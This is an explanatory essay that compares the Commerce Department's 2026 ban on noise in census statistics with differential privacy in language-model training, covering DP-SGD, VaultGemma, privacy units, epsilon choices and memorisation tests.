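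The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but it thinks the distinction between policy and statistics is central to the debate (Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026)). A department may adopt a policy of putting accuracy first, but whether a ban on noise gives users more accurate figures is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how the figures are used.

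### Why coarsening can cost more accuracy

In *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (2026), the demographer Mather introduced a tool that applies six methods to the same hypothetical census table. A smaller example shows the main difference between coarsening and noise.

Suppose five neighbouring blocks have 37 Hispanic residents in total, and a mapmaker wants to draw a district boundary between blocks A to D and block E. The table shows what the mapmaker would see under four methods. The last column adds one set of random draws from the Laplace distribution at ε = 0.5, rounded to whole numbers.

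| Area | True count | Rounded to nearest 10 | Blocks merged | Counts under 5 withheld | Noise at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | not shown | withheld | 7 |
| B | 3 | 0 | not shown | withheld | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | not shown | withheld | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | not shown | withheld | 3 |
| E | 24 | 20 | not shown | 24 | 28 |
| A to D, worked out by the user | 13 | 0 | about 30 | 0 to 16 | 15 |
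| All five, from the published figures | 37 | 20 | 37 | 24 to 40 | 43 |

Rounding removes all the Hispanic residents of blocks A to D from the count. Merging gives the exact total for the five blocks, 37, but hides which blocks people live in. A mapmaker who assumed they were spread evenly would place four-fifths of them, or about 30, in blocks A to D, where the true number is 13. Withholding small counts leaves a range too wide to be much use. The noisy figures are wrong for every block, but their total for A to D is within two of the true number.

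Other draws of the noise would give different results. The noise in each block has a typical error of about 2.8 people, so the sum of four blocks has a typical error of 2.8 × √4, or about 5.7. That is less than half the error of 13 from rounding. The comparison is reasonably fair because rounding to the nearest ten has a similar typical error per block, about 2.9 when counts are evenly spread.

The difference arises when users add figures up. The noise in each block is independent, so the errors partly cancel. Rounding errors also cancel if the counts are well spread, but small counts all round down. A hundred blocks with four Hispanic residents each would have a rounded total of zero. With noise, the total would be about 400, with a typical error of 28. This problem would be common because counts of minority groups in census blocks are very often small.

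Coarsening works better when the Bureau publishes the area a user needs. The Bureau could round the total for all five blocks separately and report 40, which is only three too many. A city or county that uses its own official figures might therefore prefer coarsening to noise. But people who draw districts, plan school catchments or study neighbourhoods often have to build their own areas from smaller ones.

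Rounded figures also give no formal privacy guarantee. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one resident of a block is Hispanic and already knows that exactly 14 of the others are. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest 10, it will report 20 if that person is Hispanic and 10 if not. The attacker then knows the answer for certain, which differential privacy with a finite ε and δ = 0 would not allow. Rounding reveals nothing about that person when the count is far from a cut-off, so the protection depends on the true count.

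The noise column omits the bias from post-processing, which makes the 2020 method look better than it was. The order does not distinguish between noise and post-processing, so it also bans unbiased noisy figures published with margins of error, like those in the Bureau's detailed tables on race and ethnicity.

No one yet knows how much detail coarsening would remove from a real census. The Bureau's earlier test of the 1980 suppression rules suggests the loss could be very large if the Bureau relied on withholding figures. Careful merging and grouping should preserve more detail.

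### The effects so far

The American Community Survey was the first major product affected. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet set a date for the one-year estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Association of Public Data Users and the Census Project called this an indefinite delay. In October the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the estimates for October 29 and released them that day.

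| Survey release | Previous edition | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| One-year estimates | September 11, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| One-year supplemental estimates | December 4, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| Five-year estimates | January 29, 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |

The dates for the previous edition come from the Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025). The main one-year estimates came out seven weeks later than the year before, while the supplemental ones, which cover somewhat smaller places, came out five weeks earlier. On December 4, 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year estimates in January 2027. It gave no exact date and promised guidance when the estimates appear, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026). These estimates usually come out in December, but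 the previous edition also came out in January, so the date alone doesn't show that the order caused a delay.

*The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, took a sample of tables with small cells from the October release and compared them with the editions for 2021 to 2024. It found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had systematically changed the tables or published less data.

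This is good news for users, but it was an easy test. The one-year estimates cover places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for the supplemental tables, so singling anyone out is relatively hard. The Bureau also plans to change the survey's methods gradually and comply fully only by 2029. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they go down to block groups, which typically have between 600 and 3,000 residents.

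County Business Patterns, which reports the number of establishments and employees by industry and county, has long relied on noise, and the Bureau is exploring alternatives. Suppose a county has two sawmills with 500 employees between them. If the Bureau publishes the exact total, the owner of the mill with 300 employees can work out that the other has 200. Adding noise to the total can prevent this. Without noise, the Bureau may have to combine sawmills with other industries or withhold the figure.

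Other economic statistics will change less. Suppression already protects most of the Bureau's economic indicators, and the Quarterly Financial Report will return to it. Some employment statistics that use state unemployment insurance records will keep their noise for now, because the Bureau's agreements with the states require it. At a meeting of statisticians in Boston on August 2, the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). They could still publish the same products in less detail.

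The largest decisions concern the 2030 Census. The Bureau describes census data as the hardest to protect because of their scale and detail, and says the order has shifted its research agenda. It plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and to use public comments to design its tests and then the census itself. Those data should give users their first look at how much detail on blocks and small groups the Bureau can publish without noise.

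## Formal privacy guarantees in large models, and how they compare with the census

The Commerce Department's ban covers only the statistics that two of its agencies publish. Companies that train language models may still use noise, and a few do. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts the training text well. That text may contain personal details, and a model can memorise passages and reproduce them. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of text can affect the parameters.

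### How DP-SGD works

A developer could in principle add noise to a trained model's parameters, much as the Census Bureau added noise to its counts, but *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) explains why this works badly. Removing one person changes a count by at most one, but nobody has a useful limit on how much one training example can change a finished neural network. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

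They added the noise during training instead, with the method now called DP-SGD. It repeats five steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to predict that example better.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
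4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to the formula

average = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

where B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The noise for each parameter has a standard deviation of σC, and σ is called the noise multiplier.

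Clipping ensures that one example changes the total by at most C, so the developer knows how much noise is enough. But text that the model predicts badly tends to produce long gradients, so clipping reduces the influence of unusual text the most. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists amplifying existing biases as one of the method's drawbacks, which resembles the complaint that census noise affected small groups the most.

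A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps. The total stays manageable because any given example is missing from most batches, and an attacker doesn't know which. Abadi and colleagues also found a tighter way to calculate this total. In one example, each batch contained 1 per cent of the data, the noise multiplier was 4 and training took 10,000 steps. The best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 for this run, while theirs gave 1.26 with no change to the training or the noise.

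The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who controls all the other training examples.

### Why private training needs large batches

The noise in step 4 does not depend on the size of the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters, the clipping limit is 1 and the noise multiplier is 0.614. The random draws for all the parameters together have a length of about

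0.614 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,400

The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can't be longer than 1,000, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum. With 518,000 examples, the sum could be up to 27 times as long as the noise, though in practice it is shorter because the gradients point in different directions. Noise averages out over many steps, but every extra step adds privacy loss.

Larger batches require more computing, and they add privacy loss because they use each example more often. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these trade-offs at Google in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, an older type that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise and without noise. From these runs they predicted how well a model would learn with other batch sizes, privacy budgets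 and amounts of data.

They found that private training works best with much smaller models. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size would ordinarily be about 10 billion parameters, but with differential privacy it was about 100 million. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was between 1,000 and 100,000.

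Extra computing also stops helping eventually. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, improvement largely stopped at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further improvement required more data or a larger ε. Raising ε alone also brought diminishing returns, so raising it together with data or computing worked best.

A developer can therefore reduce the effect of the noise by collecting more text and buying more computing, in addition to the options the Census Bureau had. The Bureau could not add residents to a block of 23 people, so it could only raise the privacy budget, divide it differently, improve the algorithm or publish less detail. The amounts of text and computing a developer needs are very large, however. McKenna and colleagues suggested that training a model with 1 billion parameters optimally could take data from 1 billion people, an ε of about 10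 and 10²³ operations.

### VaultGemma

Google tested these predictions with VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025 and described at the time as the largest and best-performing open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers more often apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, a later, shorter round of training on specialised data, which leaves the original training text unprotected. The settings below come from the VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025).

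| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 billion |
| Training text | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |

The team used short sequences because they need less computing, which left more computing for large batches. They split long documents into several sequences and combined short ones into a single sequence. Random selection produces batches of varying size, which slows the hardware, so the team padded small batches and trimmed large ones. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's own chips.

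A rough estimate from these figures is that training used each sequence about four times. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and the 100,000 batches contained about 51.8 billion sequences in total. Each sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of appearing in any one batch. The estimate is uncertain because Google included some documents up to seven times and does not state whether the 13 trillion tokens count these repeats.

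By the same estimate, VaultGemma's δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. This is higher than usual, but less worrying than it sounds, because privacy can't fail completely with Gaussian noise.

VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. The VaultGemma Team refined the method of McKenna and colleagues and used it to predict the final training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to within 1 per cent. This supports the scaling laws at that size, but the largest current models are far bigger, and nobody has published a comparable test for them.

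Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain informally, in a Google post also called *VaultGemma*, that a fact found in only one training sequence is essentially absent from VaultGemma, because the model's answers would be statistically similar if it had never trained on that sequence. To check for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. The guarantee is much weaker for text that recurs in many sequences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi found in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that VaultGemma exactly completed 7.6 per cent of a set of often-repeated passages, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 2 2B.

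VaultGemma's ε of 2 is not directly comparable with the 17.44 for the redistricting tables, even though a lower ε normally means stronger privacy. The Census Bureau protected a person's whole record, while Google protected a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's guarantee also covers replacing a sequence with a blank, not with another sequence, so VaultGemma's ε could be up to twice as large under the Bureau's definition.

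### The price in capability

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
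| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary of the average, though GPT-2 did better on three of these six tests and VaultGemma led clearly only on TriviaQA. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, while VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe and data.

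The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which fits how the guarantee works. Common patterns of grammar and reasoning appear in millions of sequences, but an obscure fact may appear in only a few, and the noise hides it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a private model often states something false instead of leaving out what it failed to learn. They fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on topics from that set. For AI topics that had not existed when the original model was trained, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9 per cent without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics.

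The difference at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance for the AI topics, but the pattern was similar for science articles. Graduate students who checked a sample also found more unsupported claims from the private model. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the effect partly to noise, which makes the model assign less probability to the right next word and more to wrong ones. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem.

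### What is in use in late 2026

Formal privacy guarantees are best established in phone keyboards. Google's Gboard suggests the next word with small language models that learn from what people type. It trains them with federated learning, in which each phone computes an update to a shared model and sends only that update, so the typed text stays on the phone. Google's server limits the size of each update and adds noise. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported more than 30 such models in over 15 countries. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the guarantee covered each user's contribution to a model's training rather than a single sequence. The models performed as well as or better than the ones they replaced.

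Large populations made this possible. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone took part more than twice. Spain has fewer users, and the first model there had ε = 8.9. Improved methods reduced this to 3.42. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had been trained on user data had a formal guarantee.

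Google also uses these small models to help train larger ones. A large model that has not seen private typing data writes artificial messages, and the small keyboard models help identify the messages that most resemble real typing. Google gives those messages more weight when it trains Gboard's proofreading model. People's typing influences the large model only through the small private models, so Google does not have to run DP-SGD on the large model.

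Apple also combines differential privacy with synthetic data. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (April 2025) reported that Apple wanted to learn about trends in how people use its AI features without collecting data from individuals. Apple limits the approach to users who opt in to sharing device analytics.

Private fine-tuning is less demanding than private pretraining because the model has already learned language from other text. Google released version 1.0 of JAX-Privacy, its software for private fine-tuning, in November 2025. Balle and McKenna (2025) write in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* that the company had already used the library in production systems. According to Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Microsoft appears to have a standard limit of ε = 4 for differentially private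 machine learning, which covers each user's data over six months.

No larger model privately trained from scratch seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a talk given by Google engineers in June, still used VaultGemma as its example of private training at scale. The rest of the talk was about fine-tuning for companies that want to use their own confidential data.

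### Training on conversations

No leading developer appears to state a formal guarantee for its main models, or for training on people's conversations with them. Google publishes ε for VaultGemma and its keyboard models but apparently not for Gemini, its main model. Desfontaines's list includes none of the leading developers' main models, but it is incomplete, since it omits VaultGemma. A developer might train with differential privacy without announcing it, but nobody outside the company could rely on that protection.

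Developers do describe other kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless users opt out, and that it filters the data to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists as training data conversations that users have agreed to share, submitted as feedback or had flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic also removes some repeated text, which makes a model less likely to reproduce it. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports that the setting that allows training on Gemini chats is on by default for adults with personal Google accounts. Users can switch it off or use a temporary chat.

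Filtering, like Massachusetts's removal of names from hospital records, may leave details that still identify someone. A person who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer may be recognisable without a name. OpenAI warns that its published filtering tool is "not an anonymization tool". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Tax that models can violate privacy in ways "far beyond what PII [personally identifiable information] filtering can detect". Filtering still removes many obvious risks without making the model much worse. It also removes some details that are repeated in many documents, where VaultGemma's kind of guarantee is weakest.

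A likely reason developers have not gone further is that it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Based on Google's evidence, a company that trained its main model with DP-SGD would have to accept a much smaller model, or much worse performance for the same amount of computing, while its competitors would not.

### How the two settings compare

| | 2020 Census | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
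| Legal duty | Title 13 forbids publishing any person's identifiable answers | General privacy laws, which differ by place and often give people rights such as access and deletion |
| Who holds the data | One government agency, whose staff swear an oath | Many companies; much of the text is also public on the web, and some stays on users' phones |
| Form of the data | One record per person, with fixed questions and answers | Free text of any length, which may describe several people or repeat the same facts |
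| Public's stake in accuracy | Everyone depends on the same official figures for districts and funding | Users can often choose another model, but errors matter in uses such as medicine |
| Repeated release | Many tables from the same records, tracked in one account | New models trained on old data, usually with no account of total privacy loss |
| Opting out | The law requires people to answer | Users can often keep their chats out of training, but people whom others write about may not know that they are included |

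Querying a privately trained model adds nothing to the privacy loss, but training another model on the same text does. Anthropic says it may reuse training material for newer models, which is normal practice in the industry.

Adding up privacy loss across releases already fails for VaultGemma. Google trained it on the same data as Gemma 2, which it had already released without differential privacy. VaultGemma adds little further risk for anyone whose text was in that data, but the two releases together have no finite ε. This is like the Census Bureau publishing exact tables and then a noisy version of them.

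The right to opt out also gives only partial protection, because a user who turns off training removes their own chats but not a friend's chat about them. The census has a milder version of this problem. One person often answers for a whole household, but the census still creates a separate record for each member.

### Is the comparison too weak to be useful?

A sceptic could argue that these differences leave little to learn from the census. The Bureau has to count everyone and publish the results, and no one else can supply the figures. A model developer can leave out sensitive text, license other data or generate synthetic data, and users can switch to another model if private training makes one worse. Census errors also harmed identifiable people and places. A town could lose funding, and a mapmaker who had to balance districts to within one person could point to an error of 300. A model's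 poor score on TriviaQA doesn't change anyone's representation in a legislature. So few people depend on models like VaultGemma that there has been no comparable public dispute over their noise.

This is a good argument against copying the Bureau's numbers or expecting the same political fight, but it is less convincing about the decisions behind the numbers. Anyone who trains a model with DP-SGD must choose ε and what it covers, tune the system without leaking the data it is meant to protect, and decide how to count later releases. The Bureau faced each of these problems in public, and it released documents and trial data that critics tested. Privacy protection can also reduce accuracy for small groups in both settings. A private model trained on a hospital's patient notes might handle common illnesses well and rare ones badly, and patients with rare illnesses, like a small tribe in the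 census, could not switch to better data.

In both settings, another reason to accept those drawbacks is that the alternative to noise may be to do without the data. In *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), Dwork and other computer scientists protest the Commerce Department's order and point out that better confidentiality methods had allowed the Bureau to share more data in finer detail. Similarly, Gboard's guarantees let Google learn from private messages, which would be hard to justify using without protection.

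The comparison with the census is closest for models trained on chats, messages or medical notes, because the organisation usually knows which person supplied each text and can limit that person's total influence on the model. Models trained on the open web fit the comparison least well, since one person's details may appear on thousands of pages written by other people.

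## Setting a guarantee for a model: whose data, which unit, what number

The census keeps one record for each person, so the Bureau had an obvious privacy unit. A developer who trains on messages, chats or web pages has to choose one. Splitting the same text into smaller units produces more of them, so the developer needs less noise for a given ε, but the guarantee for each unit then covers less text.

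### Choosing the privacy unit

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares possible units of privacy for a collection of emails. If the unit is one email, a bank account number that appears in ten of a person's emails gets much weaker protection than one that appears once. If the unit is everything a person sent, the guarantee covers all ten emails but not someone else's reply that quotes the number. The developer can instead count each email as belonging to its sender and all its recipients, but must then leave out some emails so that nobody appears in more than a fixed number.

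| Privacy unit | What one guarantee covers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Text sequence | A fixed number of tokens | Long documents and repeated text |
| Document | One email, article or chat | People who wrote several documents |
| User | Everything from one account | Facts that other people also wrote down |
| Participant | Everything a person sent or received | Messages between other people about that person |
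| Organisation | All the patients of one hospital, for example | Few datasets contain enough organisations |

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that the guarantee cover all of one user's data, or a larger unit, whenever possible. A developer can do this by capping each user at b examples and training with a guarantee of ε/b for each example. To guarantee ε = 5 for users with up to ten messages each, the developer would train at ε = 0.5 per message. More exact accounting for DP-SGD gives the same guarantee with less noise. A developer can also limit the combined influence of a user's examples, as Google does for its keyboard models. Even then, the unit is an account, so if the guarantee is ε = 1 per account, someone with two accounts gets ε = 2.

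Some private facts appear in several users' data. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob then tells Charlie. If the developer removed everything Alice wrote, Bob's message would still reveal the divorce. If each person's data has a guarantee of ε, the guarantee for a secret that appears in k people's data weakens to kε, although the secret may be no less sensitive. Brown and colleagues cite the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records that about 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing. At ε = 1 per journalist, their shared secret would have ε = 300, which in practice puts no limit on what the model could reveal about it.

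Ideally the unit would be the secret itself, but the developer would then have to find every passage that refers to it. Differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids that task. The objection is strongest for conversations and weakest for data such as a search history, which usually appears only in one person's records.

### How repetition weakens a guarantee

Google used sequences of 1,024 tokens for VaultGemma to save computing, and that choice also set how much text each guarantee covers. A 4,000-token letter spans at least four sequences, so the guarantee for the whole letter is ε = 8 or weaker.

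Repeated documents weaken the guarantee further because it treats each copy as a separate unit. *VaultGemma* reports that the team sampled documents from some sources more often than others because the sources differed in quality. A document could enter the training mix up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three.

The definition of differential privacy shows what this does to ε and δ. Suppose a passage appears in two sequences. Let D be the full dataset and D″ the dataset with both sequences blanked out. Blanking them one at a time applies the limit twice:

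Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε (e^ε Pr[M(D″) in S] + δ) + δ

The two factors of e^ε multiply to e^(2ε), and the δ terms add up to (1 + e^ε)δ. For k copies, the same argument gives a guarantee of kε, with a δ of at most k e^((k−1)ε) δ. With VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the results are:

| Copies | ε | Cap on the probability ratio | δ, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
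| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

These are loose upper limits. Adding the δ terms exactly gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for seven copies, a sixth of the figure in the table, and privacy accounting that tracked all seven copies through training would probably give a smaller ε too. But seven is only the number of times Google could sample one document. A news story or software licence that appears on thousands of web pages may have thousands of copies in the training data, which would make its formal guarantee practically worthless.

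### Two tests of memorisation

Google tested about a million training passages, sampled uniformly across sources, and found no memorisation. If the sample was effectively random, the true memorisation rate for such passages is very probably below 3 in a million. But a uniform sample contains few of the often-repeated passages that models are most likely to memorise.

Diwan and colleagues looked for those passages deliberately. They started from an existing benchmark of 100-token passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage appeared at least five times in the Pile, where its first half was always followed by the same second half. The benchmark excluded passages whose second half was just repetition. After converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 passages, on which they ran the same kind of test as Google.

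| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one attempt | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Match with under 10% of tokens changed | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Exact match, best of five attempts | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Exact match, longer continuation of 75 tokens | 4.3% | 7.8% |

VaultGemma therefore completed about 1,100 passages exactly on the first attempt. Private training seems to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by roughly a third.

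The size of that reduction is uncertain. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more, so differential privacy may explain only part of the gap. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is about VaultGemma's size and scored 10.7 per cent, but Meta trained it on different data. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how often each passage appeared in it, if at all. A model can also complete a predictable passage that it has never seen.

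Diwan and colleagues also used 200 simple prompts to request contact details. Two answers matched public information about real people, but the researchers do not treat this as reliable evidence of memorisation.

Both teams' results fit the guarantee, which is tight for text that appears in one training sequence, is much looser for text in five, and rules out almost nothing for text in fifty. In a privately trained model, unusual text is therefore the safest and repeated text the most exposed, whereas in the census, people who differed from their neighbours were the most exposed. A memorisation test should report results by number of copies, because an average over all passages hides this difference.

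### What the guarantee leaves out

The Census Bureau published three kinds of figures exactly and did not count them in its privacy budget. Private training usually leaves much more data outside the guarantee. Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only to fine-tuning, so the web text used to pretrain the model has no formal protection.

Pretraining on data treated as public makes a small ε much easier to achieve. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, give an example from ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Without other data, a leading private method classified 39.2 per cent of images correctly at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 per cent at ε = 1. In the extreme case, a pretrained model may do well on a task without using any of the private data, which gives ε = 0. A developer can therefore lower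 ε by counting more data as public.

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when it was pretrained on web data and its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because people often put information on the web for a limited purpose, and others post it without their knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, could reproduce contact details that someone had published alongside technical documents. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and truthfully state that guarantee, but the model might still reveal those contact details. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would damage trust in differential privacy elsewhere, including in the census.

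One defence of private fine-tuning is that it does protect the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes, those patients get protection they would otherwise lack, and anyone could already find the web text. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread a detail far beyond the page where it appeared. The defence seems good enough to justify private fine-tuning, but not calling the whole model private. The developer should say whose data the guarantee covers.

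It is also unclear how well these results carry over to sensitive data. Researchers have often used ImageNet as the public data and CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten categories, as the private data. All ten categories also appear in ImageNet, so the model has already learned most of what it needs. In later work on chest X-rays, however, private fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of the best non-private models.

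VaultGemma avoids the problem of unprotected pretraining, but its guarantee doesn't cover its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Google reused one it had built without differential privacy. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from strings that are common in its training text, so it probably reveals little about any one person, but ε doesn't account for what it does reveal.

Tuning on private data can also leak information, which is why the Census Bureau tuned its algorithm on 2010 data. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) ask developers to state whether a guarantee covers the trials of different settings or only the final training run. The VaultGemma team trained seven models for each configuration it studied just to find a good learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

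The Bureau listed its invariants, so users knew which figures were exact. A developer could similarly list the datasets, tools and trials that its guarantee does not cover, even if it could not describe every web page.

### Choosing ε

The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, most of them at Google, divides values of ε into three tiers and advises developers to aim for the lowest tier they can achieve.

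| Tier | ε | Assessment in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or less | Strong formal guarantee, but often makes large models much less useful |
| 2 | 10 or less | Reasonable protection for many uses |
| 3 | Above 10 | Weak or no formal guarantee, so the developer needs other evidence of protection |

The tiers apply when the unit is a user, or when each user contributes at most one example. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is for each sequence, so it doesn't put the model in the second tier. For someone whose writing filled six sequences, the guarantee would be ε = 12.

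The limit of 10 comes mainly from practice. The guide describes it as a widely used but undocumented goal, and says complex models can still perform acceptably near it. One precedent is the Census Bureau's ε of 12.2 for demonstration data. The Bureau's final ε of 17.44 is for replacing a record, while the tiers are for adding or removing one. The comparable value is roughly 9, which is in the second tier, though 17.44 would count as weak if the tiers were applied to it directly.

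Some researchers would keep ε small or stop claiming formal privacy. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, whom the guide quotes, call guarantees at large values of ε "DP in the name only". The arithmetic supports this view, since a guarantee at ε = 10 allows an attacker who starts from even odds to become 99.995 per cent certain. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also found that ordinary techniques for preventing overfitting sometimes protect about as well against known attacks as differential privacy with a large ε, and need less computing.

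The critics are right that a large ε is a weak formal guarantee, but the noise can still help. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which training at ε = 320 made attempts to extract training text from a language model 15 times less successful, and another that found less memorisation even at ε = 10⁹. One reason is that the usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the result of every training step, while most real attackers see only the finished model. These experiments are good evidence about existing attacks, but they can't show what a future attack might achieve, whereas a small ε limits that too.

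A developer can also decide how useful the model must be and look for the smallest ε that achieves it, as the Census Bureau did. *Making ML models differentially private* (Ponomareva and Kurakin, 2023) describes tuning as a balance between usefulness, privacy and computing cost. Developers usually fix two of these and optimise the third. The best argument for fixing usefulness is that if nobody wants the private model, the developer will probably replace it with one trained without noise, and the guarantee will protect nobody.

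Setting the privacy budget, ε, by usefulness gives no clear point at which to stop raising it. The Census Bureau raised its budget as users asked for more accuracy, and a company would face similar pressure from competitors. Its staff would see every loss of performance in test scores, but few people would understand the number that measures privacy loss. Setting a ceiling on ε before tuning begins would limit this pressure.

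Others would choose the noise according to the remaining attack risk. Kulynych and Honkela's work on μ supports this approach. For example, a developer might decide that an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent should detect at most 9 per cent of the users in the training data, and calculate the noise from the matching value, μ = 1. People can debate a detection rate more easily than a value of ε, and the limit holds for every attack of that kind, including ones nobody has invented yet.

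The developer must still choose which attack the guarantee should limit. Learning that someone used a popular chatbot reveals little, but learning that their notes were in a dataset of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis. For the chatbot, a limit on how often an attacker can reconstruct a message would be more relevant than a limit on detecting whose data was used. A developer could instead measure the risk by attacking its own model, but it would find only the leaks that current attacks can exploit, so these tests can support a formal limit but not replace it.

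Many developers filter their training data and remove duplicates without choosing an ε. The argument for this is that free text has no obvious unit to protect, so a formal guarantee may protect the wrong thing, while filtering removes card numbers and addresses directly. Removing duplicates also reduces memorisation with little loss in the model's performance.

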